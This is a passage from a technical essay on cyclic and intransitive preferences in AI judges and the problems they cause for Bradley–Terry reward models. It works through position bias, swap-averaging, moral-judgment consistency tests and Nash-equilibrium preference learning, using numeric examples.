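| A over B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| C over A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

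The first set ranks the answers A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A, but the average is a cycle.

A cycle created by averaging can be strong. Suppose that in the first order, A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C with probability 0.51. In the second order, C always beats A, A always beats B, and C beats B with probability 0.51. Each order has a clear ranking, but on average A always beats B, B beats C with probability of about 0.75, and C beats A with probability of about 0.75.

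If a judge has a latent reward and an additive position effect, its swap-averaged preferences always follow its rewards, so it can't produce either example. A cycle that appears only after averaging would therefore show that position affects some pairs differently from others, or that the judge has no latent reward.

### Cycles that cancel out

Averaging can also remove cycles. Suppose a judge compares the same three answers under two wordings of the instructions. With the first wording, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. With the second, all three preferences are reversed. Each pair's average probability is one half, so the judge appears to have no preferences.

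If two opposite cycles differ in strength, averaging them can produce a ranking. For example, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 with the first wording, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 with the second. On average, A then beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6.

If the two conditions differ only in display order, opposite cycles may be pure position bias, and averaging correctly removes them. But averaging can hide real inconsistency if the conditions differ in wording or in the question asked. In the AlpacaEval experiment, for example, there were cycles on individual instructions but none among the 20 systems after averaging over all 805 instructions.

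Averaging affects a mixture of rankings differently from a single ranking. If the preference probabilities from each presentation order fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because the two mixtures can be combined with half the weight on each. Averaging therefore can't create a violation of the triangle inequality, but it can remove one. Suppose the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and A to C are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.80 in one presentation order, and 0.08, 0.08 and 0.28 in the other. Neither set fits a mixture, but the averages of 0.53, 0.53 and 0.54 do.

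If averaged preferences don't fit a mixture, at least one of the original sets doesn't either, but the original sets may not fit one even when the average does.

### Moral judgments in two orders

Wasson and colleagues tested 60 individual sets of moral judgments and the averages of those sets. Each set contains one model's preferences on all 21 pairs of seven kinds of moral violation, at one severity level and in one display order. The seven kinds come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people consider wrong. They concern physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

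Wasson and colleagues prompted the model to reply only with the number of the morally worse situation. They took each preference from the probabilities of the first token, so sampling noise can't explain any inconsistency.

They checked whether each set satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, whether it had a decisive ranking that the model followed with probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and whether a mixture of rankings could produce its preferences. For the last check, a computer searched for a suitable mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings.

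The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets met each criterion, and whether the average of all 12 sets met the first and third criteria.

| Model | One ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of orderings | Average fits one ranking | Average fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes |
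| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The 36 sets with a single ranking are far more than chance would produce, because seven items almost never form a ranking when the winner of each pair is random.

The low number of mixtures is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Llama 4 Maverick's one decisive set failed the mixture test, even though the model followed a single ranking with probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. This can happen when some preferences have probabilities very close to 1 and others are slightly lower. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.99, and A beats C with probability 0.95, the sum in the triangle inequality is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.05 = 2.03, just above the limit of 2.

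People did better in a similar study, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025), in which all 28 participants satisfied the weakest criterion. But researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated choices, so their tests have to allow for sampling error, which the test of the language models did not do.

### How much the order changed

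In 8 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, the model had a ranking in one display order but not in the other. In 5 of the 30, its preferences fitted a mixture in only one order. Oh and Demberg likewise found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that biases in how the options were presented had confounded earlier results on language models' moral judgments.

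Reversing the order changed the ranking or its violations in 26 of the 30 combinations. That total includes both small changes, such as two neighbours swapping places, and complete reversals of the ranking. In 14 combinations, the model had a ranking in both orders, and the next table uses the published rankings to show how many of its 21 preferences reversed.

| Model | Severity levels with a ranking in both orders | Preferences reversed at each level |
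|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18, 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 therefore had stable rankings with a few close calls, while the other three models nearly inverted theirs. A judge that mostly followed position would also nearly invert its ranking if the experimenter used a fixed list to order the violations within each pair. Wasson and colleagues don't say how they chose which violation came first, so it is unclear whether these rankings came from such a list or from the content.

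At the second severity level, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 also each violated transitivity on a single triple, which was the same for both models and in both orders. The triple was a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. The paper lists the three in the same sequence each time, which suggests that the cycle ran in the same direction. If so, each winner won in both orders, and averaging over the orders can't remove the cycle.

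This is better evidence of a genuine cycle than the totals in the first table, because an additive position effect can't produce it in a judge with a latent reward. But it is only one triple, tested with one wording of the instructions, and the probabilities may be close to one half. Averaging over severity levels hides the cycle, since emotional care ranks above authority and authority above loyalty in both models' averages.

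### Whether the averaged ranking is an artifact

The four models whose averages were transitive all ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. Wasson and colleagues call this apparent agreement an aggregation artifact, a pattern that averaging created and that the individual sets do not have. In their starkest example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 12 sets fitted a mixture but their average did.

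The criticism is sound for the mixture test. When preferences reverse with the presentation order, averaging moves them towards one half, where almost any set of probabilities fits a mixture of rankings. Any three probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 satisfy the triangle inequality, and a judge that ties every pair can be described as using one ranking half the time and its reverse the other half. Passing the test after averaging is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses among consistent rankings.

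The criticism is less convincing for the ranking itself. Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast match none of the individual sets. This is true of DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, but in the paper's results, GPT-5.2's ranking at the fourth severity level matches its averaged ranking in both orders.

The averages also reflect differences in how severe the violations are. Each level was meant to contain violations of similar severity, but people rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation at all six levels. Averaging the human ratings over the levels gives a ranking that agrees with those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 18 of 21 pairs. The models may therefore share a ranking because they recognise which violations are more severe, rather than because they share a hierarchy of moral principles.

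Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In 2016, Davis-Stober and colleagues argued that reported violations of rationality may be artifacts of aggregation. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, denied that this explained the violations in their perceptual task. Here the question is whether averaging has instead made language models look rational.

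### What this means for swapped labels

Averaging over both presentation orders may produce a transitive ranking that the judge gives in neither order. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards 0.5, 1 and 0, and being shown first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds of winning. If the experimenter lists the answers as A, B, C and shows the earlier one first in each pair, the judge ranks them A, B, C. If the experimenter reverses every pair, the judge ranks them C, B, A. The swap-averaged ranking is B, A, C.

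In this example, though, the average is the only one of the three rankings that matches the judge's rewards. A developer can therefore defend the average by arguing that display order has no moral content and is unrelated to the quality of an answer. Training also uses the average, because a reward model that receives labels from both orders equally often, and never sees the order, can only learn the averaged preference. If that preference is transitive, some assignment of rewards gives the right winner for every pair, even if the preferences within each order are cyclic.

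This defence justifies averaging over presentation orders but not over severity levels. A judge may have good reason to rank loyalty above fairness for one pair of violations and below it for another. Wasson and colleagues draw the same distinction. They leave it to moral experts to decide whether rankings should change with severity, but treat changes with presentation order as undesirable. A reward model also scores individual texts, not principles, so it needs a consistent ranking of the seven violations at each severity level, not one ranking across all levels.

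The defence also fails when someone uses the judge only once. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives a single sampled response, so individual interactions can differ even when the average looks stable. A person who asks Grok 4.1 Fast which of two acts is worse presents them in one order, and may never learn that the other order would have reversed the answer.

Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and severity levels together, but never over the two orders alone. Averaging over only the orders would give 30 sets of swap-averaged preferences, which are the ones that matter for swapped labels. The researchers published the probabilities, so others could run this test. The published rankings already settle a few cases. GPT-5.2 had identical rankings in both orders at the third and fourth severity levels, so its swap-averaged preferences at those levels must have the same rankings.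 At the second level, the swap-averaged preferences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 must contain the shared cycle if it ran in the same direction in both orders.

### Why mixtures can fit poorly and still predict well

Only 13 of the 60 sets of moral judgments exactly fitted a mixture of orderings, yet Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted held-out choices better than a single model. These results are compatible because a mixture can have a lower prediction error than a single model without fitting the judgments exactly.

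Each Bradley–Terry component is itself a mixture of orderings, so the predictions of Chawla and colleagues' model always satisfy the mixture criterion, even if the true probabilities do not. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95, and a mixture can produce 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96. This difference of 0.01 per pair would hardly affect a prediction score, but it changes the result of the exact test from fail to pass.

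The disagreement can look larger than it is because the two papers use similar names for different models. Chawla and colleagues reject the "random utility model", by which they mean one fixed reward per item plus independent noise of equal size. Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" for any mixture of orderings, which includes the mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose as the alternative.

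Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to choices pooled over four wordings and both orders, while Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Pooling makes a mixture easier to fit, and when Wasson and colleagues pooled their data, a mixture fitted the choices of four of the five models. The extra components in Chawla and colleagues' mixture may therefore partly describe differences between prompts rather than changes of standard between runs.

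The two studies also differ in whether the models reasoned before choosing. Some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested did, so their reasoning and verdicts could vary between runs. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models and read the first token, before any written deliberation. They leave open whether deliberation would make the choices more transitive. The AlpacaEval experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, because GPT-4-Turbo produced about twice as many cycles when it wrote an explanation before its verdict.

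## What cycles do to a Bradley–Terry reward model

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on cyclic preferences still produces a ranking. Training finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the judge's. No rewards can match a cycle exactly, so the closest ones depend on how often the dataset compares each pair. More labels reduce random error in the rewards but don't remove the mismatch. The harm depends on how strong the cycle is and how developers use the rewards.

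### The closest fit to a cycle

Suppose a judge's swap-averaged preferences are p(AB) = 0.9, p(BC) = 0.6 and p(CA) = 0.6, and the dataset has the same number of labels for each pair. These preferences form a cycle and break the product rule, so no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce them.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the log loss. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that this loss equals a constant plus a sum of errors, one per pair, each weighted by that pair's share of the comparisons. Each error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from predicting the fitted probability instead of the true one.

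In the example, the best rewards are 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

| Pair | Judge's preference | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The fitted order is A, C, B, although C usually beats A and B usually beats C. This order gets two of the three winners wrong, while A, B, C would get only one wrong. The fit maximizes likelihood rather than the number of correct winners. A beats B so heavily that the fit places them far apart, and it places C halfway between them because C beats A by the same margin as it loses to B.

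To see where the order comes from, set the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward to zero. With equal sampling, this gives

Σ p(ij) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where both sums run over the opponents j of answer i. Each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. Adding one half to both sides, as if each answer also played itself, turns the right-hand side into the same increasing function of r(i) for every answer. An answer with more expected wins must therefore have a higher reward. Here A has 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 expected wins, C has 1.0 and B has 0.7.

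Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove a more general version in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. The order still follows average win rates when some answers appear more often than others, provided the two answers in each pair are drawn independently. Opponents that appear more often then count more toward each win rate.

Ranking by average win rate is correct under strong stochastic transitivity and equal sampling, but it can fail even without a cycle if only weak stochastic transitivity holds. In Xing's example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C, which correspond to probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.88. A beats both other answers, but B has 1.28 expected wins and A has 1.20, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

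### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, the preferences favour none of the three answers. The Bradley–Terry ranking then depends entirely on which pairs the dataset contains.

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and C–A | Fitted p(AB), p(BC), p(CA) | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | all equal |
| 8 : 1 : 1 | 0.66, 0.42, 0.42 | A, C, B |
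| 1 : 8 : 1 | 0.42, 0.66, 0.42 | B, A, C |
| 1 : 1 : 8 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.66 | C, B, A |

The judge is the same in every row. The model fits the most common pair well and gets the other two winners wrong. Spearing and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. If all pairs of moves meet equally often, the model correctly rates the moves as equal but predicts a win probability of one half for games whose outcome is certain. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the model rates rock highest.

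*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bradley–Terry reward models perform like random guessing on a dataset of cyclic preferences, which fits these examples. A strict ranking of three answers in a cycle gets either one or two of the three pairwise winners right, so a randomly chosen ranking gets half of them right on average.

Uneven sampling can also produce a wrong order when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Tang and colleagues construct five players with a clear ranking but include only four of the ten possible pairings:

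| Pairing | Probability that the first player wins |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.99 |
| 2 against 4 | 0.70 |
| 4 against 5 | 0.51 |
| 3 against 5 | 0.99 |

The fit rates player 3 at 4.60 and player 2 at 0.89, although player 2 would beat player 3 with probability 0.6. Because the four pairings form no loop, the ratings reproduce all four probabilities exactly, so a good fit doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

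Preference datasets are often even sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that these datasets typically compare each answer only once, giving N/2 comparisons for N answers. The reward model generalises beyond those comparisons by scoring answers on features of their text, so preferences between kinds of answer can conflict even when no single prompt has a cycle in its labels. For example, a judge might prefer cautious answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to brief ones, and brief answers to cautious ones, with each comparison appearing on different prompts. A model that generalised from these features would tend to favour the winner of the most common comparison.

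Pukdee and colleagues also show on real data that a reward model's accuracy depends on its training comparisons. They trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, using the same language model to represent the text. They then tested all four on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, to 82.2% for the one trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs. They attribute part of the difference to how well each dataset's comparisons cover the distinctions in the test set. The experiment does not show that cycles contributed.

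### Error that more data does not remove

Pukdee and colleagues built two sets of artificial preferences to separate the effects of a wrong model from those of too little data. The first set followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For the second, they changed the probabilities so that no rewards could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting rewards the same. The table gives the error in the learned rewards and the average error in the predicted probabilities.

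| Comparisons | Reward error, exact model | Reward error, changed preferences | Probability error, exact model | Probability error, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

In both cases the rewards moved towards the same target. But with the changed preferences, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average after 131,072 comparisons. More labels mainly helped the model find the best available approximation.

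Tang and colleagues state this as an equation for ratings that update after every game:

total loss = misspecification error + regret.

The misspecification error is the loss of the best fixed ratings, chosen with hindsight. Regret is the extra loss from learning the ratings as the games arrive. For Elo with N players and T games, average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T), so 100 times as many games reduces this bound to a tenth.

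The misspecification term includes the randomness of the outcomes, which no model can predict. In the cycle with preferences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best Bradley–Terry rewards have an average log loss of 0.652. Predicting the true probabilities would still give 0.557, so only the remaining 0.095 comes from using one reward per answer.

Many guarantees for reward models leave out the error that cycles cause because they assume a true reward. Sun and colleagues, for example, prove that the prediction error of a neural reward model shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Their proof assumes that every answer has a fixed true utility and that the difference between an annotator's errors on two answers follows a logistic distribution. A judge with cyclic preferences violates these assumptions.

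A short argument shows what happens to a guarantee about the chosen answer. Suppose the best Bradley–Terry probabilities differ from the judge's by at most ε on any pair, and limited data add an error of at most δ. The answer with the highest reward has a predicted probability of at least 1/2 against every rival, so the judge prefers it with probability at least

1/2 − ε − δ.

More labels reduce δ but leave ε unchanged. In the example, ε is about 0.20, so the guarantee for A is about 0.30 even with unlimited data. A's actual worst result is 0.40, against C. In the cycle of three 0.7s, every answer loses to one of the others 70% of the time, so no method that picks a single answer can guarantee a win rate above 0.30.

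### When training changes the comparisons

The argument above uses the largest error on any pair, but training minimises the average error over the comparisons in the dataset. That average can be small even when the pairs that matter later have large errors. In the 8 : 1 : 1 example, the predicted probabilities are wrong by 0.09 on average over the training comparisons, but by 0.28 for A against C.

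This matters because the language model being trained (the policy) changes which answers appear. If it learns to avoid B, the well-fitted comparison between A and B becomes irrelevant, leaving the comparison between A and C, where the reward model picks the wrong winner.

Collecting new labels on the policy's own answers would correct that error but can create another. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the policy, Tang and colleagues' result implies that the new reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the policy. The table applies this to the cycle of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win.

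| Policy's answers | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | A |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.57 | C |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 | B |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.43 | A |

If a developer repeatedly retrained the reward model and moved the policy towards the model's top answer, the policy could go from A to C to B and back to A, even though each reward model was the best fit to its own labels. All three answers would have the same win rate only if the policy produced A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time.

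Real training involves many more answers and usually smaller steps, so it may settle where this example does not. But the example shows why fresh labels alone do not solve the problem.

### Cycles among many answers

Cycles become harder to avoid entirely as a judge compares more answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that majority cycles arise under mild conditions and concludes that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

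That result concerns majorities among many labellers, where the voting paradox can create cycles. An AI judge is a single model, and its averaged preferences could follow one reward. The result therefore applies most naturally to a judge whose standards vary between runs, or to a panel of different judges.

The existence of a cycle is also little indication of how many pairs a ranking will get wrong. Thirty answers form 4,060 triads, so even if only 0.1% of triads are cyclic, a prompt will have about four cycles on average. As in the earlier examples of upsets, a ranking may still give the right winner in all but one pair.

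### Does only the order matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones, and that it does not need accurate probabilities. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would therefore do, and an ordinary binary classifier can work as well as a Bradley–Terry model.

This defence works when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Doubling every reward, or replacing each with its rank, would not change which answer is kept, so inaccurate probabilities are harmless here if the order is correct.

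Reinforcement learning usually depends on the size of the rewards too. It commonly maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference model, which is usually the language model before this training. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

The fitted rewards are 0.42 for A and 0 for C. If β is 0.1 and the reference model produces both answers equally often, the optimal policy produces A about 65 times as often as C, although the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time. Doubling the rewards without changing β would preserve their order but raise the ratio to about 4,200.

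The order-only defence also requires a correct order to recover. A cycle has none, so the developer has to argue instead that choosing the wrong answer does little harm.

The AlpacaEval experiment gives that argument some support, because GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common among systems of similar quality. If each answer in a cycle beats the next with probability 0.52, whichever answer the reward model picks, the judge would prefer another one only slightly more often than not.

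But a preference can be close to one half even when one answer is much better. Xing points out that a comparison can also be hard because the difference that matters is difficult to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle but important error. A wrong choice could then have serious consequences. Xing's argument is about human evaluators with limited attention, but an AI judge that misses the error would produce the same kind of label.

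In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, giving each language model a single score lost an average of 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 bits after a correction for sampling noise. A fair coin flip carries one bit. These figures measure the loss from using one score per language model, not one reward per answer.

Other label errors can be larger. Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the reward of every long answer. When a long and a short answer are equally good, it prefers the long one 62% of the time. On such pairs, a reward model that learns this bias loses about 0.045 bits per comparison relative to the correct preference of one half, more than ten times the uncorrected Arena figure. Xing notes that the Bradley–Terry model can represent a bias exactly if it amounts to a fixed bonus for each answer, as this one does, so the fit does not reveal the problem.

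Earlier results suggest the same. When Yu and colleagues filtered out verdicts that disagreed with a ranking, agreement with human preferences rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In the AlpacaEval experiment, correcting for length brought the system ranking much closer to the human ranking than comparing every pair of systems did.

A model that can represent cycles may predict worse when data are scarce. Tang and colleagues compared single-number rating systems with more flexible ones on eight datasets from games, sport and Chatbot Arena. A single-number system had the lowest prediction loss on seven, although the difference on Chatbot Arena was tiny. On StarCraft, with about 39 games per player, Elo had a loss of 0.571 and a version that could represent cycles had 0.583. On the card game Hearthstone, with about 4,600 games for each of 27 types of deck, the flexible version did slightly better,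 with a loss of 0.685 against Elo's 0.690.

Their explanation is that flexible models have lower misspecification error but, because these models have more to learn, higher regret. Unlike these rating systems, reward models learn from text, so flexibility could start to help at a very different number of labels.

### A wrong formula or a cycle

A judge may have a latent reward even if the Bradley–Terry model fits its preferences poorly. The logistic function may just be the wrong link, the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. Sun and colleagues show how the link follows from assumptions about the errors in each answer's perceived quality. Gumbel errors lead to the Bradley–Terry model, and normally distributed errors lead to the Thurstone model.

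An earlier example had rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and a constant position effect of 2, which gave averaged preferences of 0.61 for A over B, 0.61 for B over C and 0.74 for A over C. With equal sampling, the closest Bradley–Terry fit predicts 0.62, 0.62 and 0.73. The fit gets the order right and nearly matches the averaged preferences, but neighbouring fitted rewards differ by 0.5 instead of 1.

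A different link repairs this completely. If the model uses

F(d) = [σ(d + 2) + σ(d − 2)] / 2,

the original rewards fit the averages exactly. A developer who keeps the two display orders separate can estimate the position effect instead of guessing it.

Changing the link function does not let a reward model reproduce a cycle among three responses. For any increasing link F with F(0) = 1/2, a preference above one half requires a positive reward difference, and the three differences around the cycle cannot all be positive because they sum to zero.

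The same distinction appears in the Hodge decomposition. Okahara and colleagues note that it can split preferences into a reward part and a cyclic part after any link has converted the probabilities into differences. In the position example, the logistic link gives a nonzero cyclic part, which disappears under the correct link. In a majority cycle, all three differences around the loop are positive under every link, so their sum cannot be zero.

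Tests of the Bradley–Terry model alone cannot make this distinction. Tang and colleagues randomly reversed the order of the players to remove any first-move advantage, then rejected the model on all eight of their datasets. But averaging over the two orders makes the probabilities depart from the Bradley–Terry formula even when the first-move advantage is constant, so part of the misfit could have come from the averaging, and the rejections are not evidence of cycles.

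A different link function also cannot fix the earlier example, where the preferences are 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C, even though it contains no cycle. If the pairs are sampled equally, maximum likelihood gives B and C the same reward, although the judge prefers B. The developer could recover the ranking A, B, C by training on the majority winner of each pair instead of the probabilities, but this would discard how strong each preference was.

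## Learning from preferences without assuming a single reward

General-preference methods train a language model on a pairwise preference function without reducing it to one score per answer, so the function can contain cycles. Training aims for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Several papers report gains over Bradley–Terry reward models, but cycles are not the likeliest explanation for most of those gains. Whether a developer should reproduce a judge's cycles depends on whether the cycles are mistakes.

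### A preference function that allows cycles

The most direct preference function is a language model that reads the prompt and both answers and returns the probability that the first is better. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* starting from a prompted AI judge and refining it on human preferences. Such a model can represent any cycle, but it can also have position bias, so it still needs the order swap. It also requires many calls. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28, or 56 in both orders.

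The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems by reading each answer separately. It gives an answer a list of coordinates instead of one reward. In the simplest version, answer i has two coordinates, x(i) and y(i), and the score of i over j is

s(i, j) = x(i) y(j) − y(i) x(j).

The logistic function turns this score into a probability. The score is a skew-symmetric product, meaning that exchanging i and j reverses its sign, so the two probabilities always sum to one. Eight answers need only eight calls, and the model's input has no display order.

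This is the same formula as in the two-number model that Lee and Chen describe. It reduces to the Bradley–Terry model if y is constant, and it can produce a cycle if the answers lie on a circle:

| Answer | Angle | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Paper | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The score of rock over scissors is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. Scissors over paper and paper over rock have the same score, so the first option in each pair wins with probability 0.70. In training, Zhang and colleagues multiply the score by 10, which raises the probability to 0.9998.

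In a circular model of preferences, each answer beats every answer less than half a turn ahead of it. Answers that all lie within half the circle therefore form a ranking, and a cycle of preferences has to go all the way round.

The cycle from the previous section, with p(AB) = 0.9, p(BC) = 0.6 and p(CA) = 0.6, has log-odds of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The points (1, 0) for A, (−1, 2.20) for B and (0, −0.41) for C reproduce it exactly. These points are at different distances from the centre, but Zhang and colleagues fix the length of every answer's coordinate list at 1 to keep training stable. With only two coordinates, that rule allows a three-answer cycle only if the largest log-odds are smaller than the other two combined. This cycle fails that condition because 2.20 is larger than 0.82. A second pair of coordinates makes the cycle possible because it can hold the length left over from the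 first pair. Zhang and colleagues tested up to four pairs.

Two coordinates on a circle also cannot represent a cycle of three answers together with a fourth that beats them all. The fourth answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the cycle doesn't fit within half a circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle cannot be represented together with an answer that beats all its members. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary reward difference to the skew-symmetric score. With a large enough reward, the fourth answer beats all three members of the cycle, whatever their skew-symmetric scores.

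### A policy that no other policy beats

When preferences can form a cycle, there may be no best answer, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game. Two players each choose a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the preference function determines how often one player's answer beats the other's. The goal is the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. Because both players have the same options, this policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

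For the cycle of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the policy produces A, B and C. Each answer's win rate against the policy, minus one half, is:

- for A: 0.4b − 0.1c
- for B: −0.4a + 0.1c
- for C: 0.1a − 0.1b

If one of these were positive, an opponent could win more than half the time by always giving that answer. Setting all three to zero gives a = b and c = 4a. The probabilities must sum to one, so a = 1/6, b = 1/6 and c = 2/3.

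Each answer's share is proportional to the strength of the judge's preference between the other two. C gets the largest share because the strongest preference is for A over B. The Bradley–Terry fit to the same cycle ranks A first, so a policy that maximises that reward always produces A. The table gives the win rates of both policies, counting two identical answers as half a win.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against an answer chosen at random |
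|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1/6 A, 1/6 B, 2/3 C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reward model's choice does better than the equilibrium against a random answer and worse against C. The equilibrium protects against the strongest competing answer, but a user may see only one answer. Under the equilibrium, one user in six receives B, which loses to A 90% of the time.

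If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium policy always produces it, even when the Bradley–Terry fit ranks a different answer first. In Xing's earlier example, which contains no cycle, A beats both other answers, so the equilibrium policy always produces A, although the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

Munos and colleagues point out that maximising reward and maximising win rate can favour different policies even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose one policy's answers have reward 10 a fifth of the time and reward 0 otherwise, while another's always have reward 1. The first policy has twice the average reward but wins only 42% of comparisons with the second. Changing the objective can therefore change an experiment's results even if the judge's preferences contain no cycles.

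### Why self-play can circle the answer

Solving three equations is easy, but a language model can produce far too many answers to list. Most methods instead improve the policy step by step. The game is symmetric, so the policy can serve as its own opponent, an idea that *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces to Munos and colleagues and to Swamy and colleagues. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu and colleagues, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, the preference function estimates each answer's win rate against the others, and training raises the probability of the answers that win most:

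new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(η × win rate of y against the old policy).

The step size η controls how far each update moves the policy. In the three-answer cycle, no update brings the policy closer to the equilibrium. Each update changes the Kullback–Leibler distance to the equilibrium by log E[exp(ηw)] − η/2, where w is the win rate of an answer drawn from the current policy. The η/2 term appears because the equilibrium ties with every policy in this example. A policy also ties with itself, so w averages one half, and by Jensen's inequality the change is positive unless all three win rates are equal. The policy moves around the equilibrium and slowly away from it.

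The average of all the policies along the way does approach the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. But using that average requires storing many versions of a large language model, as Munos and colleagues note. With their method, Nash-MD, the last policy converges. At each step, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and a fixed reference policy, and the update starts from that blend. After T steps, the distance to the solution is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the reference.

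The penalty also changes the solution. With τ = 0.1 and a reference that produces A, B and C equally often, the method converges to 39% A, 13% B and 48% C. Always answering C beats this policy 52.6% of the time. A smaller τ gives a solution closer to the true equilibrium but a weaker guarantee on how fast the method converges.

These proofs assume the algorithm can set each answer's probability directly, but real training adjusts parameters that each affect many answers. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this more realistic case and proves that simple self-play converges with high probability. It also finds a possible limit on the method's stability and proposes a stabilised version, Nash Prox.

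### Where the measured gains come from

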